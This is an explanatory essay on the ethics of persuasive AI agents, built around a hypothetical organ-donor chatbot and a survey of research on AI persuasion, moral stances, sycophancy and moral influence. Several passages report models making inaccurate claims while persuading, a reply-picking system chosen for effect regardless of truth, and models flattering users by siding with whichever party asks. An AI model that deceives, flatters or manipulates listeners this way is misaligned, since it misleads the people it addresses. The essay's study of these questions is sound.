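# Ethical stances in persuasive AI agents

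## Machines that persuade, and three questions about their ethics

A persuasive AI agent is a computer system that talks with people to change what they believe or do. Some urge smokers to quit or hesitant patients to accept a vaccine. Others argue for a policy, raise money for a charity or sell a product. Recent ones run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose each reply instead of picking it from a stock of prepared sentences. The ethics of such systems concerns the means they may use, the ends they may serve, what listeners are entitled to know about them, and whether a machine that argues about right and wrong should have a moral position of its own.

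### Persuading, informing, coercing and nudging

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence what others believe, feel or intend through communication. Informing can also influence people through communication, but without that intent. A leaflet that gives the number of people waiting for a kidney may well move a reader to register as an organ donor, but if its writer would be just as content with a reader who declined, the leaflet informs. It becomes a means of persuasion if the writer includes the number because it tends to move people and leaves out facts that might discourage them. A reader cannot always tell the difference from the text alone.

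Coercion changes people's options and can leave their minds unchanged. A fine for staying off the donor register would lead people to register even if they still thought it a bad idea. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, without removing any option or making it much more expensive or difficult. A form with the donor box ticked in advance is a nudge, and so is a law that counts every adult as a donor unless they opt out. Nudges often work best on people who give the matter no thought, whereas a persuasive conversation needs their attention. One website can do both, with a chat that argues for registration and a large green button underneath it.

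Writers disagree about whether deception counts as persuasion. BJ Fogg, the Stanford researcher who named this field, defined persuasion in *Persuasive Technology* (2002) as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception. Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, count lying as one persuasive strategy among others, such as plain argument and appeals to emotion. The wider definition seems preferable. Under Fogg's definition, a chatbot that lies to get people onto the donor register is not persuading them at all, which settles by definition what ought to be a moral question. The wider definition also fits the experiments, in which language models mix accurate and inaccurate claims in one conversation without any instruction to lie.

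### Whose aim the persuader serves

The *persuader* is the AI system that tries to change someone's belief, attitude or action through conversation, and the *listener* is the person it addresses (called the "persuadee" in the technical literature). The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model behind the persuader, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it for a purpose. They are sometimes the same organisation.

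A definition of persuasion that requires a deliberate attempt is hard to apply to machines, because it is far from clear that a program intends anything. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, answered that a computer inherits its intent from people. Endogenous intent comes from those who make the technology, exogenous intent from those who provide it to others, and autogenous intent from users who adopt it to change their own habits. These correspond quite closely to the developer, the deployer and the listener. Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans, in *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots*, argue that people must bear responsibility for a chatbot's methods and their results, because a chatbot cannot form intentions or make choices of its own.

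A present-day persuasive system involves the aims of three parties. The developer decides in training which positions the model will argue for and which it will refuse, the deployer adds instructions, and the listener has her own reasons for opening the chat. With a stop-smoking programme this hardly matters, because the deployer's aim matches the smoker's long-run interest. Persuading someone to become an organ donor is harder to justify, because the benefit goes to a stranger on a waiting list. The listener gains at most the satisfaction of having signed up, so the deployer cannot claim that the persuasion was for the listener's own good.

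### A chatbot for the donor register

Suppose, then, that a health service in a country where adults must sign up as organ donors wants a chatbot for its website. It could build any of these:

- The *balanced* version lays out the considerations on both sides and has no aim as to what the listener does.
- The *undeclared* version argues for registration, and nothing on the screen tells the listener so.
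- The *declared* version argues for registration and tells the listener that the health service has set it to do this.
- The *stance-stating* version adds to that declaration whether it judges, itself, that people ought to register.

The undeclared and declared versions may use the same arguments word for word, but the declared version includes *intent disclosure*, which means telling the listener that the AI is trying to persuade them, and of what. The stance-stating version adds *stance disclosure*, which means telling the listener which ethical position the persuader takes, or that it takes none. *Identity disclosure* means telling the listener that the speaker is an AI, and the health service could include it in any of the four versions or leave it out.

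### Holding a stance, arguing from one, disclosing one

An *ethical stance* is a position on what is right, wrong, good or bad. It may concern a single question, such as whether people ought to register as donors, or be a general framework, such as the utilitarian view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. The question of whether a persuasive machine should "take an ethical stance" is ambiguous, because taking a stance may mean holding one, arguing from one, or disclosing one.

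People often separate these in their professional work. A barrister can argue for an acquittal without believing her client is innocent, and no one in court takes her speech as a statement of her own beliefs. A teacher with firm views on abortion can chair a class debate on it and keep them to himself.

The same distinctions apply to the donor chatbot. In its undeclared version, it argues from an *assigned stance*, a position someone has instructed it to argue for. That stance does not show how the underlying model would answer if a user asked it, without the instruction, whether people ought to register. It might give the opposite answer, or a different answer each time. A model with no settled judgement can just as easily produce the sentence "I believe everyone should register", which tells the listener about a stance that does not exist. Holding a stance therefore matters a good deal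 to disclosing one, since the disclosure can be true only if there is some fact about the model to report. It matters much less to arguing for one, since the case for registration is as strong or as weak as its premises, whoever presents it.

Keeping the questions apart is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. A listener might complain that the machine was pushing its morals on her. If she objects to the model having moral leanings at all, her complaint is with the developer and how it trained the model. If she objects to the health service picking a side, only the balanced version will satisfy her. If she would have been happy to hear one side of the argument had she known it was one side, a single sentence saying so at the top of the chat would be enough.

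### The message and the act

Moral judgements about persuasion also differ in which action they judge. *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016) points out that persuading someone to do something always involves two actions. The persuader performs a communicative act, using some strategy, and the listener then performs, or does not perform, the act the persuader wanted. Most earlier ethical work had looked at the listener's act. But a persuader can use contemptible means to get people to do something admirable, or make an honest case for something they ought not to do.

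The two verdicts can also conflict. Stock and colleagues imagine a system that wants a householder to take polluting waste to a distant depot but has no convincing argument for the trip. It could lie about a fine, or it could give a sound argument for the less good option of separating the waste, labeling it clearly and leaving it in the building's basement. The lie would bring about the better act through a worse message. They leave the dilemma open, but it matters for design because someone who cares only about outcomes would build a different machine from someone who cares only about honesty.

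In the donor register case, the same conflict arises whenever true considerations would not persuade a listener but a false one would. The distinction also shows that disclosing a persuasive purpose does not make a message honest. The declared version of the chatbot could accurately announce its purpose in the first line and then invent a dying child in the third. Even a completely truthful message does not show that the listener ought to register.

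### From captology to large language models

Fogg called the study of computers as persuasive technologies "captology". He introduced the name in 1997 at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Ethics was on the agenda from the start. CHI 97's *Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* (1997) lists a discussion of the ethics of captology alongside sorting out terms.

The systems built over the next decade were mostly hand-built, and health was among the first fields to use them. The STOP system generated letters tailored to individual smokers, and its developers published an account of it as a failure. PORTIA argued for healthy eating with a model that combined arguments and emotions. Al Anaissy and colleagues describe a later system similar to the donor example, a chatbot by Chalaguine and Hunter that argues for Covid-19 vaccination. The chatbot opens with its claim, and the user types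 an objection. It then estimates which concern the objection expresses, such as side effects, and replies with the next unused rebuttal on that concern. If its confidence is below 40 per cent, it gives one of three general replies instead. The conversation ends if it fails to recognise a concern after using all three. Users found the chatbot more persuasive than a web page with the ten rebuttals it used most.

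In a system of this kind, the ethics of the message depends largely on editorial choices. People prepared the rebuttals, and a hospital's ethics committee could read all of them in an afternoon. Guidelines of the period therefore addressed designers, as did the principles that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published in 1999.

Marco Guerini and Oliviero Stock proposed something more ambitious in 2005, in a fifteen-minute talk called "Toward ethical persuasive agents" at CMNA, a workshop on computational models of natural argument. Their model gave the persuader itself modules for ethical reasoning, which Stock and colleagues describe as logical and "meta-planning" modules. An ordinary planner looks for a sequence of messages that will get the listener to act, while a meta-planner compares such plans and can rule some out. A donor chatbot built this way might find three ways to get someone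 to register: citing waiting-list figures, appealing to guilt, or making a false claim about the law. It would assess them morally before using any of them. Guerini and Stock later worked with Pianesi, using adapted trolley dilemmas to study which persuasive messages people consider acceptable.

This proposal was made in 2005, about machines that could barely hold a conversation. A language model can now write fluent persuasion using any of the three routes on request, and no committee reviews the text beforehand. The idea that ethical judgement must be part of the running system still holds up rather well.

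### How strongly conversational AI persuades

How much these ethical questions matter depends on whether machines can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group, and the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved it by almost 12.

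Both models were more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message of their own, GPT-4o by 41 per cent and GPT-4.5 by 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each candidate reply would shift the listener, and let it pick the best of at least twelve. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a GPT-4o release from the previous August. A deployer therefore does not need the most powerful system on the market. The researchers also estimated that a system optimised for persuasion in every way they studied would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed to begin with, but nearly 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Persuasion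 and inaccuracy rose together, but the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model became no more convincing when it was told to make facts up.

These figures compare AI with no persuasion. Compared with human persuaders, AI for some time showed little advantage. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of g = 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. (Hedges' g is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples; 0.2 conventionally counts as small.) But about three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average hides a good deal. Seven of the estimates came from single written messages. The search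 for studies ended in May 2025, so the result is a sound summary of an earlier generation of models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. Three of their four experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policies. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Every effect below is in points on the 0–100 scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

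| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI conversations in their own experiment. The others come from a pooled estimate.)

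The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by one point, which was not statistically significant. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI tied exactly with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides, and hardly from eloquence.

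The fourth experiment is the closest to the donor register, because it measured what people did. Listeners talked either with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with their listeners in September 2026. Among those who answered again, five to ten months on, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is a serious limit for a political campaign that begins months before the vote. It matters less for a donor register, because signing up takes a few minutes and the entry stands until the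 person withdraws it, so the effect only has to last until the person has filled in the form.

These numbers may not carry over to a health service's website. A pound is a small stake compared with one's organs, and the listeners were paid volunteers who stayed for a median of ten minutes or more, which visitors to a website may not do. The experimenters also did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the AI's lead over the experts may not hold for a health service that tells the public it is using an AI.

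## What it means for a machine to hold an ethical stance

Suppose a visitor asks the donor chatbot whether people really ought to register, and it replies, "Yes, I believe they should." Any of four things could be true of the system that produced this reply:

- It *produced a moral sentence*. Every language model can do this, and can produce the opposite sentence a moment later.
- It *argued an assigned stance*. The health service's instructions favour registration, and the chatbot will favour it for as long as those instructions stand.
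- It has a *stable disposition* to judge this way. Without the instructions, and however the visitor phrased the question, the model would still come down in favour of registering.
- It *believes* that people ought to register. On some accounts a stable disposition already amounts to belief, while others also require the right internal states, or consciousness.

The sentence is on the screen, and the instructions are in a file at the health service. Establishing that the machine has a disposition takes many trials. Philosophers still disagree about what would establish that it has a belief, a dispute that began long before chatbots existed.

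### The sincerity condition

A person who asserts something presents herself as believing it. Philosophers of language such as John Searle therefore attach a *sincerity condition* to assertion, which requires speakers to assert only what they believe. A liar breaks this condition, but someone who is honestly mistaken does not.

The condition applies only to what speakers assert in their own name, so a barrister's closing speech does not break it, and neither does a chatbot that sets out "the case for registering". It also matters little for facts that a listener can check. If the chatbot gives the correct number of people waiting for a kidney, that number is useful to the listener whether or not the chatbot is sincere.

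"I believe you ought to register" is different, because she cannot look up whether she ought to. She mostly learns from it that someone has considered the question and reached a conclusion. If no one has, she learns little from the sentence, but it may still persuade her.

Whether machines have beliefs is disputed, so the condition is more workable if it is based on what a listener expects when a system says "I believe". She expects the system to give the same judgement to someone else, in another conversation, without being instructed to. A persuader should then present a moral judgement as its own only if it has a stable disposition to make it, which people can measure without settling whether it has beliefs. On a stricter reading, a machine without beliefs can never meet the condition and should make no moral assertions. On a laxer one, such a machine makes no assertions, so the condition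 does not apply, but the listener is just as misled. The dispositional reading assumes, though, that a disposition is enough for a stance, and there are two well-known reasons to doubt that.

### A character, a disposition, or bullshit

One reason to doubt that a machine can hold an ethical stance is that there may be no speaker behind its words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a language model that continues text. The operator puts a hidden description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues the script as that character plausibly would.

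They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. A chatbot's "real view" on organ donation could likewise be made up at the moment of asking. On this account the system cannot state a falsehood in good faith and cannot deliberately deceive, so it is neither sincere nor insincere. Mallory (2023) defends a related view, fictionalism, which treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

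*Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) reports a good objection from the philosopher David Chalmers. He argues that if a system always behaves as its character would, it realises that character rather than merely playing it, because calling the behaviour role-play no longer helps predict or explain it. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further as assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) keeps the idea of characters for finished products, but holds that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that users talk to this character.

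A defender of the role-play view can answer that models do drop their characters. As Berger and Dung point out, nobody has settled how persistent a character must be to count as real, and two systems that behave identically may work differently inside. The defender's answer works well for the donor chatbot's advocacy, which disappears when someone deletes the instructions, but less well for any leaning left by the developer's training, which remains.

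The disposition account has a long history in the philosophy of mind, where dispositionalism is the view that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates a narrow version, which counts only dispositions to behave and to form other mental states, from a wide version, which adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. A model could in principle meet the narrow version by reliably judging, arguing and choosing as a supporter of registration would. Nobody knows whether any model meets the wide version. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" instead. A system has a quasi-belief if it is useful to interpret its behaviour as showing belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. A quasi-belief would satisfy the workable reading of the sincerity condition.

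In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take seriously the possibility that machines have beliefs, and they consider instability potentially the most serious threat to it. A small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which hardly looks like the result of a settled view. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and make statements that do not match its beliefs.

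Neither reply helps a moral persuader much. If each conversation has its own believer, the health service creates a new believer in registration whenever a chat opens, and "I believe you should register" becomes true just because somebody typed an instruction. If the model's stable goal is to please, its moral judgements are insincere. Anyone who wants to credit a model with a stance has to show that its moral judgements are steadier than the objection implies.

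The other reason for doubt comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt argued that a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether his words are true as long as they have the effect he wants. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the term to chatbots in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. On this view, a chatbot that tells people they ought to register is bullshitting even if that is true.

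One objection is that training does reward some accuracy about the world, since a model that represents the world predicts text about it better. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could infer the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a model can keep track of facts without caring whether its moral claims are right, so the charge still applies in a narrower form, and how well it fits depends on how the persuader works. Hackenburg and colleagues' reply-picking system fits Frankfurt's description almost perfectly, because it chose replies for their predicted effect, regardless of whether they were true. A chatbot that reliably withdrew a claim after a sound objection would fit it badly.

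### Testing for a held stance

If an ethical stance is a stable disposition, it should show in the model's behaviour. To check, a tester can reword the question, put the model under social pressure, compare its stated views with its choices, and give it reasons to change its answer.

A model that favours organ donor registration when asked about "giving the gift of life" but opposes it when asked about "letting surgeons take your organs" has no stance on the matter. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale, and reworded a fifth of them twice. Depending on the model, the most probable answer was the same in all three wordings for only 50 to 75 per cent of those dilemmas. But the models ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order.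 The models seem to have fairly firm leanings without exact positions, so a model could be said to favour organ donation on the whole, but not to hold a more precise view of it.

To test the effect of social pressure, Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 questions with two possible answers, then asked again with an added line saying, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of them. The strongest wording changed about 37 per cent of the moral answers, whether it pointed towards the benchmark's preferred answer or away from it. On factual questions, models changed 40 per cent of their wrong answers when the line favoured the right one, and 32 per cent of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one.

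Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction, but their data support this only weakly. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral labels 50.3 per cent of the time, about the same as a coin toss. If the labels are almost unrelated to a model's own verdicts, there is little reason to expect pressure towards them to work differently from pressure away from them. The overall rate at which models changed their answers is more informative, and it varied widely. Misleading pressure overturned about 10 per cent of the moral answers of Llama-3.1-70B that had matched the benchmark, and 68 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's.

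Wang and Koch tested group pressure by having three other copies of a model argue with it from positions the experimenters had assigned. Most of the stronger models kept to their first answer with even one ally among the three. When all three opposed them, the five stronger models gave up their first answer in 41.5 per cent of trials, and the two weaker ones in 91.5 per cent. (Giving it up means that the model ended with less than half its probability on that answer.)

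Users can also pressure a model without intending to. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers to suit the user. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a moral form of it, in which a model takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever party the user is. Suppose a man dies after registering as a donor. His daughter wants to refuse the donation, his son wants to honour it, and each asks a chatbot who is right. A morally sycophantic model tells each of them that they are right. Wang and Koch cite earlier experiments in which models affirmed both sides of the same conflict.

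*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how models judge an act in a story about someone else with how they judge the same act when the user says she did it. Models sometimes softened a negative judgement for the user, but more often they withheld it and became agreeable or non-committal. Information about the user's emotional state often led them to avoid evaluating the act at all.

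However, a change of verdict is not always sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's message may contain evidence, in which case a new answer may be a rational update. Asking about the same facts on behalf of each party mostly avoids this problem, since two contradictory verdicts cannot both be right.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), who worked at Anthropic, studied real use of the company's chatbot, Claude. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than for facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each conversation, meaning any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to guide a reply. This gave 3,307 distinct values for the chatbot. The most frequent were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism, in 22.9 per cent, and transparency,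 in 17.4 per cent, all of which might be expected of a good assistant.

Claude supported the user's values in about 43 per cent of these conversations, reframed them in 7 per cent and resisted them in 5 per cent. In most of the rest, there was no user value to respond to. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1 per cent of cases where it was supportive and 1.2 per cent of cases where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is sycophancy or ordinary responsiveness. Claude's strong resistance came mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content, and Claude tended to state its own values outright when it resisted or reframed the user's.

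These figures are decent evidence of a stable disposition in extreme cases, such as refusing to help with a hacking attempt, but much weaker evidence of one on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as whether people have a duty to give their organs to strangers. Using Claude to assess Claude may also have biased the labels, although human reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of those they checked.

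In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 16 values by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which mattered more in each possible pair. They then had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas and worked out a second ranking from the values their choices favored. In one dilemma, a monitoring AI discovers that another AI has overstated how well a drug works, but telling the truth would deprive terminally ill children of their treatment.

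The models' stated rankings of values had almost nothing in common with the rankings implied by their choices. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 0 means no relation and −1 a complete reversal. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first when choosing. Their choices were also more consistent across settings than their statements were across phrasings. This gap is a good reason not to find out a model's values by asking for them, but one should not read too much into it. The choices were still written answers about imaginary cases, and a person might also rank privacy low in the abstract but defend it strongly when somebody's medical file is at stake.

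*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the beliefs that researchers attribute to a model help to predict what it does in one-off decision problems. It concludes that attributing beliefs can be useful, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. A persuasive agent's stated values can also be compared with how it treats its listener, which has real consequences. If a fundraising chatbot says it values honesty and then invents a statistic to win over a hesitant visitor, the invention is better evidence about its values than the statement.

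A held stance should give way to a good argument and withstand a bad one. Steadiness alone is not enough, since a recorded message is steady too. Wang and Koch showed models arguments for positions at varying distances from their own. The models closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap when the position was at most two points away on the seven-point scale, but only 7 to 24 per cent when it was four or more points away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness and clarity explained little of this.

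The apparent source of a view also affected whether models adopted it, which should not happen if they hold views for reasons. The researchers took a position that a model had not favoured and falsely presented it as somebody's previous answer. GPT-4o came to prefer that position in 91 per cent of trials when the answer was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. Newer models adopted positions attributed to themselves much less often, in 12 to 42 per cent of trials. Even so, once a model had adopted a planted position, an argument for its original view often failed to change it back. For seven of the eight models, 26 to 47 per cent of the planted positions survived such an argument.

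Wang and Koch observe that people have the same weaknesses and suggest that models inherited them from human text. Neither their study nor Kim and Flanigan's compares a good argument with a bad one for the same conclusion. Openness to reasons is therefore the sign with the least evidence, though it matters most for a moral stance.

### A persuader that cannot be persuaded

Openness to reasons also matters to the listener, who may feel that anyone arguing with her should be willing to listen. Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse complained in Diplomatic Courier in 2024 that a persuasive chatbot risks nothing in the conversation and has very little chance of being persuaded itself. A user might get it to concede a point, but that momentary agreement would not be a change of belief.

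They argue that when people exchange reasons, each of them might change their position as a result. A persuasive chatbot never will, so in their view it is not exchanging reasons with its listener, however much the conversation sounds like a discussion.

Suppose a donor chatbot can concede. A visitor explains that her faith requires burial with the body intact, and that she has thought about this for years. The chatbot acknowledges that its arguments do not answer her objection and stops pressing. An hour later, it opens with the same arguments when it talks to someone else of the same faith, because the model does not change when a conversation ends. Esposito and colleagues expected the developer to use such concessions in training, but nothing guarantees this.

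Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a closely related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that having a belief requires being obliged to revise it given strong contrary evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A system that cannot revise in response to evidence would then have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do revise within a conversation, by adapting to its content, and that people forget things too.

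This reply is stronger than it may first appear, because the visitor's reasons changed what the chatbot did next in that conversation, and she lost nothing when it later forgot them. But the comparison with human forgetting makes the chatbot seem more like a person than it is. People who forget one argument usually remember others, and their views gradually change over the years because of what they have been told. The chatbot would return to exactly the same position even after a thousand visitors had made the same unanswerable objection, because the health service's instructions set that position.

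The other premise is too strong. A barrister will not change sides halfway through a trial, however good the prosecution's case, but the jury knows she is an advocate and can still weigh her arguments. A chatbot's arguments can likewise be worth hearing even if its conclusion is fixed. The objection shows only that such a chatbot should not present itself as thinking the question through with the listener, for example by saying "let's work out what's right for you".

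A health service that wanted a real exchange could mostly achieve one with two changes. It could let the chatbot concede the conclusion as well as individual points. It could also have staff, who can be persuaded by listeners' reasons, read recurring objections and change the chatbot's instructions when the objections are good.

### Whose stance it is, and who answers for it

The donor chatbot involves up to three stances. The view that people should register as donors belongs to the health service, which chose it and can withdraw it at any time. The developer contributes the dispositions that remain whatever instructions the health service writes, such as a reluctance to lie or to help with a crime, along with rules on when the model may voice opinions. The model has its own stance on donation only if it would make the same judgement without the health service's instructions.

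Before launch, the health service can test whether the model, given no instructions, favours registration. It could ask the question in fifty phrasings, have supposed experts and supposed donors' relatives contradict the model, give it cases in which it must choose, and offer it good and bad arguments on both sides. If the model favours registration nearly every time, and changes its answer mainly in response to good arguments, the version of the chatbot that states a stance can truthfully report that the model leans this way even without instructions. If the answers vary widely, that version should report that the model has no settled view. Neither result is evidence about whether registering is right. The chatbot could also argue from the listener's convictions without claiming to hold any itself.

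Answering for a stance requires more than having one. It requires explaining the stance to people who object, putting right any harm it does, and acting differently afterwards. A chatbot can produce explanations, but it cannot compensate anyone and will not remember the complaint. Responsibility would therefore stay with people even if a model passed every test, and Al Anaissy and colleagues also place it there. The role-play account supports the same conclusion. Shanahan and colleagues consider a chatbot that somebody has maliciously prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. If the chatbot is only playing a dishonest salesman, the person who wrote the prompt is responsible for the dishonesty.

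Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot expresses a stance that nobody wrote. Suppose the health service's chatbot tells a grieving visitor that her refusal to donate is selfish. The health service never asked for that, and the developer never trained the model to talk about donation in particular. The health service should still answer to her, because it offered the chatbot to the public and can switch it off. It may have a complaint against the developer if the model does not behave as the developer told customers to expect, but that is between the two organisations, and the visitor should not have to sort it out before she gets an apology.

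## How a machine's moral stance changes its listeners' views

Responsibility for a chatbot's moral stance matters more if users adopt that stance. The experiments with UK adults showed that language models can shift opinions about policies, but people may hold their ideas of right and wrong more firmly. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a moral framework built into a chatbot spreads to its users. Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often resist moral persuasion because they suspect the speaker has an agenda, and many think machines have none. But people also tend to distrust algorithms on moral questions, because moral judgement is partly emotional and they think of algorithms as unfeeling.

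### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one with utilitarian principles and one with deontological ones. Utilitarians judge acts only by their results. Deontologists judge them by rules and duties, so they may hold that killing an innocent person is wrong even if it would save several others. Both could support an organ donor register, utilitarians because it saves lives and deontologists because we have a duty to help others when it requires little sacrifice. They would be more likely to disagree about a law that took organs from everyone who died. Utilitarians might accept it for the lives it saved, while deontologists might object that the state was using people's bodies without their consent.

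The first experiment had 124 participants and three sessions. Participants first judged alone whether the act described in each of 20 moral dilemmas was appropriate. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a judgement after each discussion. The discussions averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

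### Measuring the two inclinations separately

Lyu and colleagues scored the answers using *process dissociation*, a method that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It gives each person separate scores for utilitarian and deontological inclinations. Simply counting how often someone accepts a harm for the greater good would not show whether she accepts it because she cares about the lives it saves or because harming people doesn't bother her much.

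The frameworks conflict in ten of the dilemmas, because the harm leads to a better result overall. For example, a surgeon might kill one patient and use his organs to save five. These are *conflict dilemmas* (technically, "incongruent"). In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to justify it, such as killing the patient to spare five others mild discomfort. These are *agreement dilemmas* ("congruent"), because the harm is wrong under both frameworks.

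The method assumes that a person's utilitarian inclination decides her answer with probability *U*. When it does not, her deontological inclination makes her reject the harm with probability *D*. When neither inclination decides, she accepts the harm. Let *A* be the share of agreement dilemmas in which she rejects the harm, and *C* the share of conflict dilemmas in which she does. Either inclination makes her reject the harm in an agreement dilemma, but only the deontological one does so in a conflict dilemma:

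*A* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*C* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

*U* = *A* − *C*

*D* = *C* / (1 − *U*)

The table shows the scores of an invented participant who at first rejects the harm in seven agreement dilemmas and three conflict dilemmas. It also shows how her scores would change if a chatbot strengthened just one of her inclinations.

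| | Agreement dilemmas rejected | Conflict dilemmas rejected | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| More utilitarian | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| More deontological | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

A participant who accepted the harm in all 20 dilemmas would score 0 on both inclinations, although she would look perfectly utilitarian in a simple count of the conflict dilemmas. The formula for *D* divides by zero when *U* is 1, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five people across their two experiments who gave perfectly utilitarian answers.

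### Two weeks later

Lyu and colleagues evidently standardised their scores, so a difference of 1 is one standard deviation. The reported scores average zero over all participants and sessions, and some of the deontological means are negative, although the formula for *D* can't produce negative values.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
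| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened participants' inclination toward its own moral stance by a little over 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and did not significantly change their inclination toward the other. Two weeks later, 72 per cent of the deontological gain and 81 per cent of the utilitarian gain remained. Lyu and colleagues infer that the utilitarian effect lasts better, because only the deontological score fell significantly between the last two sessions. But the deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, and with about 60 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

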